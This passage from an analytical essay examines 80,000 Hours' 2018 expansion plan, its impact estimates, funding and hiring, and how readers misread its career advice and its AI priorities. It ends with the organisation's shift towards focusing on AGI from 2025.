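The target rests on an estimate that a full-time advisor with enough tier 1 applicants would eventually produce 1,000 points per year of work. To get there, 80,000 Hours started from a past rate of 1.9 points per hour. Over 900 hours that gives 1,710 points, which it reduced to 1,000 mainly because the past results might have been lucky. But the appendix's own table shows a rate of 1.3:

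| People advised in | Number advised | Hours | Rated-100 changes | Points per hour (updated weightings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | 267 | 596 | 4 | 1.3 |
| June–December 2017 | 278 | 889 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 2018 | 219 | 560 | 1 | 0.4 |

At 1.3 points per hour, an advisor produces 1,170 points a year. The central estimate of 1,000 is still below that, but the allowance for luck shrinks from 42% to 15%. That is a small margin for a rate that depends on four people. 80,000 Hours estimated the 2014–2016 total from the four rated-100 changes by assuming that they made up their usual 70% of all points. With only three such changes, the rate would have been about 1.0.

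Career changes take time to reach a high rating, so the lower rates for later years are less worrying than they look. When 80,000 Hours compared groups from summer 2017 onwards after the same length of time, it found no clear trend. The figures also include work by the rest of the organisation, and 80,000 Hours suggested dividing them by two or three to isolate the effect of advising. The plan does not do this, though it does count about 1.3 years of other people's work alongside each advisor's year. If Ajeya Cotra's later correction applied equally here, it would halve the 1,170 points to 585.

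The hours in the table also conflict with the staff's guess that they had spent between 0% and 20% fewer hours on advising in 2018 than in 2017. The table lists 889 hours for seven months of 2017 and 560 for all of 2018, a drop of at least 37%. If the table is right, less time spent on advising could account for the whole 24% fall in rated-10 changes, and there is much less reason to fear that the advice had become less effective.

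Two further assumptions in the plan look optimistic. 80,000 Hours expected engagement to keep growing by 60% a year, which would quadruple it in three years. It expected the number of tier 1 applicants to grow too, to about 2,000 a year, but much of the growth in 2018 came from people listening for longer, which does not necessarily produce more applicants. 80,000 Hours also wrote that costs would grow about 2.5 times and that the cost per point would stay roughly the same. If points grew fivefold, the cost per point would have to halve.

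80,000 Hours acknowledged that it might run out of tier 1 applicants, fail to find skilled enough staff, or be unable to manage an organisation of that size. It intended to stop hiring if returns fell, but the results of advising take years to appear, so it might notice a drop late.

### Money was the smaller problem

80,000 Hours spent about $1.36 million in 2018. Its expansion plan required about $3.04 million for 2019 and $3.57 million for 2020. 80,000 Hours wanted to raise both years' costs at once so that it would end 2019 with 12 months of reserves. It needed to raise $4.7 million, which was the two-year total of $6.62 million minus $1.63 million in cash and $300,000 in income it expected without further fundraising.

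By the time it published the review, 80,000 Hours had raised $4.3 million of this, leaving a gap of $400,000. That was just over the yearly cost of three new employees, at its estimate of $120,000 each. Donors had also committed $2.7 million to the next round. Open Philanthropy's two-year grant of $4.8 million made up about two-thirds of the $7 million raised or committed across both rounds, so the plan depended heavily on one funder. Smaller sums came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Effective Altruism Meta Fund and individuals.

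### Hiring after the review

80,000 Hours hoped to add 5.9 full-time-equivalent staff in 2019 and 4.5 in 2020, which would bring its total to 23. By April 2019 a researcher and an advisor had accepted offers, but neither would start until near the end of the year. It had also hired a job board manager on a 12-month contract.

In 2020, 80,000 Hours aimed to add a net 2.5 staff but counted only one hire, Luisa Rodriguez, who was not due to start until summer 2021. It attributed this partly to giving hiring too low a priority. Two recruitment rounds for its internal systems team failed because it looked for experience as an office manager or personal assistant, when it should have looked for unusually capable people who shared its mission. It changed its approach and filled that role in September 2020. The technology team tried out contractors when it should have recruited a developer, and the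 candidate it eventually chose turned down the job in January 2021. 80,000 Hours said it would still rather miss a hiring target than make a mediocre hire.

80,000 Hours later reported 14.7 full-time-equivalent staff in 2020, about two more than in December 2018, when the plan had called for ten more. It spent $3.15 million that year, less than the $3.57 million in the expansion budget. In its 2020 review, 80,000 Hours sought another $1.73 million and expected to get it without a public appeal.

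The team reached 24.1 staff in 2022, about a year later than planned, and the number of advising calls rose from 284 in 2020 to 1,423. 80,000 Hours had stopped using the points by then, so there is no way to tell whether the larger team came near 10,000 points a year. 80,000 Hours had 50 staff when it advertised eight more positions in May 2026, and it still described staff capacity as "one of our biggest bottlenecks".

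## Did readers understand what 80,000 Hours prioritised?

All the career changes that 80,000 Hours rated 100, and most of those it rated 10, were in global catastrophic risk or in supporting areas such as building effective altruism. But most of its web traffic went to the career guide, which opened with articles on job satisfaction and donating 10% of one's income. The part on the world's biggest problems came fifth. 80,000 Hours wrote in the appendix that the guide should probably open with how to choose a problem, the risk of human extinction, or longtermism.

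The traffic figures suggest that the mismatch was only partial. Six of the most viewed pages in 2018 belonged to the guide and had about 699,000 views in total, compared with 327,000 for the page that lists the most pressing problems. But many people saw the list of problems first. About 246,000 visits began on that page, compared with 284,000 on the guide's four most common entry pages.

The guide could also lead people to the priority areas indirectly. Zac Kenton discovered effective altruism through the guide while doing a doctorate in theoretical physics. He joined Giving What We Can, became involved in the movement and decided to switch to AI safety. An advisor at 80,000 Hours later put him in touch with researchers, and he became a postdoc in machine learning at Oxford. Staff were more worried about people with similar backgrounds who had stopped reading the site, some of whom had told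 them that the advice seemed too simple.

80,000 Hours released a new version of its problems page in 2018 and published its list of priority paths. It thought the list was probably its most important writing that year because "our views about which paths are best were not clear before". It also published suggestions for people with particular skills. The podcast gave more advanced readers the depth that the guide lacked.

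The key ideas series was meant to replace the guide, but it remained unfinished. In the autumn, staff realised that a short summary, combined with existing articles, could have replaced the guide straight away. 80,000 Hours listed the delay as a mistake that had perhaps lost it hundreds of tier 1 applicants. But advising was already full, so staff could not have advised most of them that year.

### Outdated advice and confusing terms

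The guide encouraged people to build career capital early, meaning skills, contacts and credentials that would help them do more good later. It emphasised career capital that is useful in many fields, and some keen readers concluded that they should go into consulting, software engineering or tech start-ups. By the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours thought these were rarely the best early choices for someone focused on its top problems. It believed most such people should enter a priority path directly or perhaps go to graduate school.

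80,000 Hours planned to publish a clarification in January 2018. Staff drafted two long articles that year but published neither, because Benjamin Todd had too little time to write. The old page stayed online without a warning until a reader complained in November.

Staff also became less sure of one of the reasons for the new advice. They began 2018 believing that work done soon was worth much more than the same work done later, which was a reason not to spend years building career capital. By December they also gave some weight to the opposite view. They still favoured entering a priority path directly, but an article written in January might have needed revising within the year.

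The phrase "talent gaps" caused a different misunderstanding. 80,000 Hours had promoted it since 2015 to explain that its priority areas needed people as well as donations. Some readers took it to mean that any capable person could find a job in those areas. In November 2018 the organisation published *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* to correct nine misconceptions, and wrote that the confusion was "partly our fault".

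These fields lacked people with specific and often rare skills, such as machine learning researchers who could do field-defining work and also understood AI safety. Because few people have such skills, a gap may be a sign that most people cannot easily help. 80,000 Hours estimated that a typical hiring process accepts 1–10% of applicants. Even an organisation so keen to hire that it accepted three times that share would reject at least 70% of them.

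Staff sometimes called an organisation "talent constrained" if someone who could get an important job there would contribute more by taking it than by earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate). This definition applies only to people who could get the job and doesn't account for how hard it is to get. 80,000 Hours proposed instead to name the particular skills a field needed.

80,000 Hours was also unsure how good someone had to be to work on AI safety. In early 2018 some leading people in the field told it that researchers should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programmes in machine learning. Its career review gave the top ten as the standard, but staff still did not know which was right. They recommended technical AI research to fewer people, and the number of top plan changes in that field fell. Some of the people advised in 2017 were still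 following the older, less demanding advice. Staff did not trust the new standard enough to tell these people to change their plans, and thought the studies they had chosen would also prepare them for AI policy, engineering or earning to give.

Disagreements within the movement about how to present AI policy also made it difficult to write about, and slowed 80,000 Hours down whenever it wanted to publish on the subject. 80,000 Hours made some progress on the framing, but published less than it had expected about one of its highest priorities. It concluded that it may have been inefficient to invest so heavily in a career path before its pioneers had framed it clearly.

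80,000 Hours struggled to keep its advice up to date because it had few writers and hundreds of old pages. It planned to add a warning to old articles automatically, and staff would have to remove the warning if the advice was still accurate.

### Who was the advice for?

The reader who complained about the career capital page was lexande, an EA Forum user. In *Towards Better EA Career Advice* (2018), lexande also wrote that the site was vague about what it took to get particular jobs and offered little concrete help with backup plans, which most people aiming for very competitive careers would need. Many of lexande's friends felt "demoralized, alienated, and hopeless" after reading the site. The career quiz recommended the British civil service whatever answers lexande gave, without asking whether lexande was British. The quiz was the site's third most viewed page in 2018, with about 196,000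 views, although staff had already removed most links to it.

Todd apologised for the career capital page and added a note to it. He thought the underlying disagreement was about whether 80,000 Hours should give broad advice to a large share of graduates who wanted to do good, or concentrate on the few people able to fill the most important roles in its priority areas. Because its staff was small, improving the site for one group would make it worse for the other.

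Todd favoured the narrower vision because the priority areas seemed to most need a small number of people in key roles, and because a few large career changes were easier to bring about and track than many small ones. He also thought plenty of ordinary career advice already existed, while almost nobody else was applying the core ideas of effective altruism to careers. Lexande replied that most existing advice was terrible, often outdated or based only on people who had succeeded. Todd agreed that it was usually bad and said this had been one reason for starting 80,000 Hours.

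80,000 Hours had some evidence that broader advice did little. Its career reviews of allied health, web design and executive search took a long time to write, attracted little attention and led to no plan changes that it knew of. But one commenter objected that this tested the articles only on the movement's existing audience. Advice for a wider public might need to reach different people before it could work.

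Others in the discussion thought the site was aimed at people in the "top half of Oxford". One wrote that it implicitly treated a programmer who earned $200,000 and donated $60,000 a year as a failure. Todd said staff would consider this a significant success. If 80,000 Hours was mainly responsible and the money went to a fund for long-term causes, the change would roughly rate a 10, putting it in the top 150 of all time. A commenter estimated from survey figures Todd had linked to that the same donation to global health or animal welfare would probably rate only a 1. A reader who stopped after the guide's chapter on donating would have had little reason to expect such a large difference.

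80,000 Hours kept its narrow focus, which it was "fairly confident" would do more good over the coming years, and planned to aim even more at people aged 25 to 35 with relevant experience. It promised to make its intended audience clearer and to consider saying more openly how competitive its top suggestions were. It also argued that readers overestimated the difficulty of some priority paths, because many graduates could get a valuable government job. It left one-on-one advice on global health and factory farming to other groups. When a commenter on lexande's post suggested a sister organisation for the broader audience, Todd replied that this would take up one of his key managers and that people might not know which organisation to use.

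No one knows how many readers felt demoralised. People who answered the impact survey overwhelmingly said the content motivated them, even though 80,000 Hours had asked for negative feedback. But the survey probably missed readers who had given up on the site, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged that they were hard to find.

### Why the first impression mattered

The narrow focus mattered more because many newcomers discovered effective altruism through 80,000 Hours. In the 2018 EA Survey of people in the movement, 25% of those who first got involved that year had heard of it through 80,000 Hours, compared with 13% for 2017 and 9% for 2016. 80,000 Hours had become the largest single source of new members just as it was narrowing the group it wanted to advise. One commenter on lexande's post said that local groups routinely sent new members to the site long before anyone knew whether the priority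 paths would suit them.

80,000 Hours linked its rising share to the growth of its web traffic since 2015. Traffic was flat in 2018, so this does not fully explain the last jump. Some people may have joined the movement a year or more after first visiting the site, and 80,000 Hours suggested that other routes into the movement had declined. The EA Survey also missed people the site had put off.

*After one year of applying for EA jobs*, posted on the Forum under a pseudonym in February 2019, described how the "talent gaps" message had felt to a job applicant. The writer reported spending seven to eight weeks of full-time work applying for 20 positions in longtermist work, movement building and related fields such as grantmaking, and receiving no offers. They had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers. They felt that the movement had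 begged for people and then explained that "we meant capable people. Not you", though they knew that nobody had literally said this.

The applicant reached the final stage for one of the 20 jobs, head of research operations at the Global Priorities Institute. 80,000 Hours had helped to fill what appears to be the same vacancy, and called this its headhunting programme's most important work so far. Another applicant wrote in reply to the post that they had spent at least 101 hours on specific applications in 2018. They were able to do this because they had savings and could always move back in with their parents.

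The complaint was about the whole movement, and many of the applications probably came before 80,000 Hours published its clarification. 80,000 Hours still concluded that it had contributed to the problem by not saying clearly enough that there were valuable jobs outside effective altruism organisations. It had written a post to say so, but thought it should have written several and discussed it on the podcast. It later recorded episodes on this and expanded its job board, almost entirely with jobs at other kinds of organisations. In April 2020 it published a post on which career services it did not plan to provide.

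80,000 Hours also asked people whose careers it admired to criticise it anonymously. One person quoted in *Anonymous contributors answer* thought the movement had come to believe in "like 10 legitimate career paths", and 80,000 Hours' list of priority paths did have ten entries. Another thought 80,000 Hours wrote as though everyone would read its posts in full, including the corrections, but that most people remember only a simplified version of the headline.

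### When readers thought it cared only about AI

The most engaged readers made the opposite mistake. In November 2019 a Forum post described 80,000 Hours as having "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". Early in 2020 Brenton Mayer, a staff member, asked several highly engaged members of the movement how important they thought AI was to 80,000 Hours compared with other longtermist priorities. He then asked the staff for their actual views.

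The members thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to other longtermist work, two to five times as highly as it did. For example, if staff had considered an AI career twice as valuable as one in biorisk, these readers would have guessed four to ten times. They also thought 80,000 Hours wanted about twice as much of the movement's work to go to AI as it really did.

The poll was informal, and 80,000 Hours did not publish how many people it asked or the exact questions. It covered only highly engaged members, so it cannot show what ordinary visitors believed. It was also hard to say what 80,000 Hours thought, because its staff disagreed. In its review of 2021–2022, the organisation said it had also made a mistake by not settling what counted as an official view.

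Still, the impression is understandable. The review and appendix describe seven people's career changes in detail, and four of those people had gone into AI safety or AI policy. The typical tier 1 applicant was interested in AI safety, and AI policy was the only priority path with its own specialist advisor on staff.

To correct the impression, 80,000 Hours published longer lists of problems and careers and released a podcast episode in which the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned the effective altruism movement's focus on AI. It decided against saying bluntly that most people in the movement should not work on AI, because AI safety was still its top priority and an earlier blunt post about earning to give had put more people off the idea than intended.

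By July 2022, 80,000 Hours thought its recent content had probably understated how important it considered AI. The correction may have gone too far, or staff may have become more worried about AI while the articles stayed the same, but 80,000 Hours does not say which in its note.

Newcomers might not have realised how strongly 80,000 Hours preferred longtermist work to global health, while engaged readers exaggerated how strongly it preferred AI to other longtermist work. Newcomers who began with the guide read about job satisfaction and donations. Engaged readers had followed 80,000 Hours for years, knew its list of priority paths, listened to the podcast and talked to other people in the movement. Repeating that AI mattered most would have helped newcomers but misled engaged readers further. The evidence for the newcomers' mistake is weaker, because it rests mainly on the guide's contents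 and staff conversations with readers.

### The turn towards AI since 2025

In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours publicly announced that it would focus on helping people prepare the world for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but its focus on AI had varied over time and between programmes. For example, advising already favoured people interested in AI, while the podcast covered a wide range of topics.

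The announcement also said that older material on other subjects would stay online but might be harder to find, and that new articles on topics unrelated to AI were unlikely for the foreseeable future. 80,000 Hours called the change a bet that might not pay off. It pointed people with other priorities to organisations such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, which offer some of the broader advice that in 2018 it had hoped others would provide. Jess Binksmith, a staff member, hoped the explicit focus would make the website "more clear and transparent" about its views.

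In a later statement of its strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) described dangers such as AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power and biological risks made worse by AI as the most pressing problems in the world "by a considerable margin". It has been less definite about timing. Until January 2026, its announcement of the shift referred to AGI by 2030. The announcement now refers to AGI "within the next decade", and 80,000 Hours explains in a footnote that it thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030.

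80,000 Hours has also brought back the career guide that staff had wanted to replace in 2018. It released a second version between 2023 and mid-2025, and Penguin Random House was due to publish a new edition in May 2026. The guide still focuses on having a fulfilling career that does a lot of good, but 80,000 Hours added two chapters on AI, covering its effects on jobs and why it is the most pressing issue facing society.

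In July 2026 the job board stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Its manager explained in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that experienced people could do much more good by working on AI and its risks. About 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI since the 2025 shift. That figure partly reflects what the board offered, because 80,000 Hours had already raised its standard for other jobs. The manager acknowledged that the decision could be wrong and recommended other job boards.

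80,000 Hours still lists junior jobs in those three fields on its job board, mainly so that people can build career capital. It hopes they will later use their skills to work on AI, though employers often advertise the jobs for other reasons. It has promised to make this clearer on the board.
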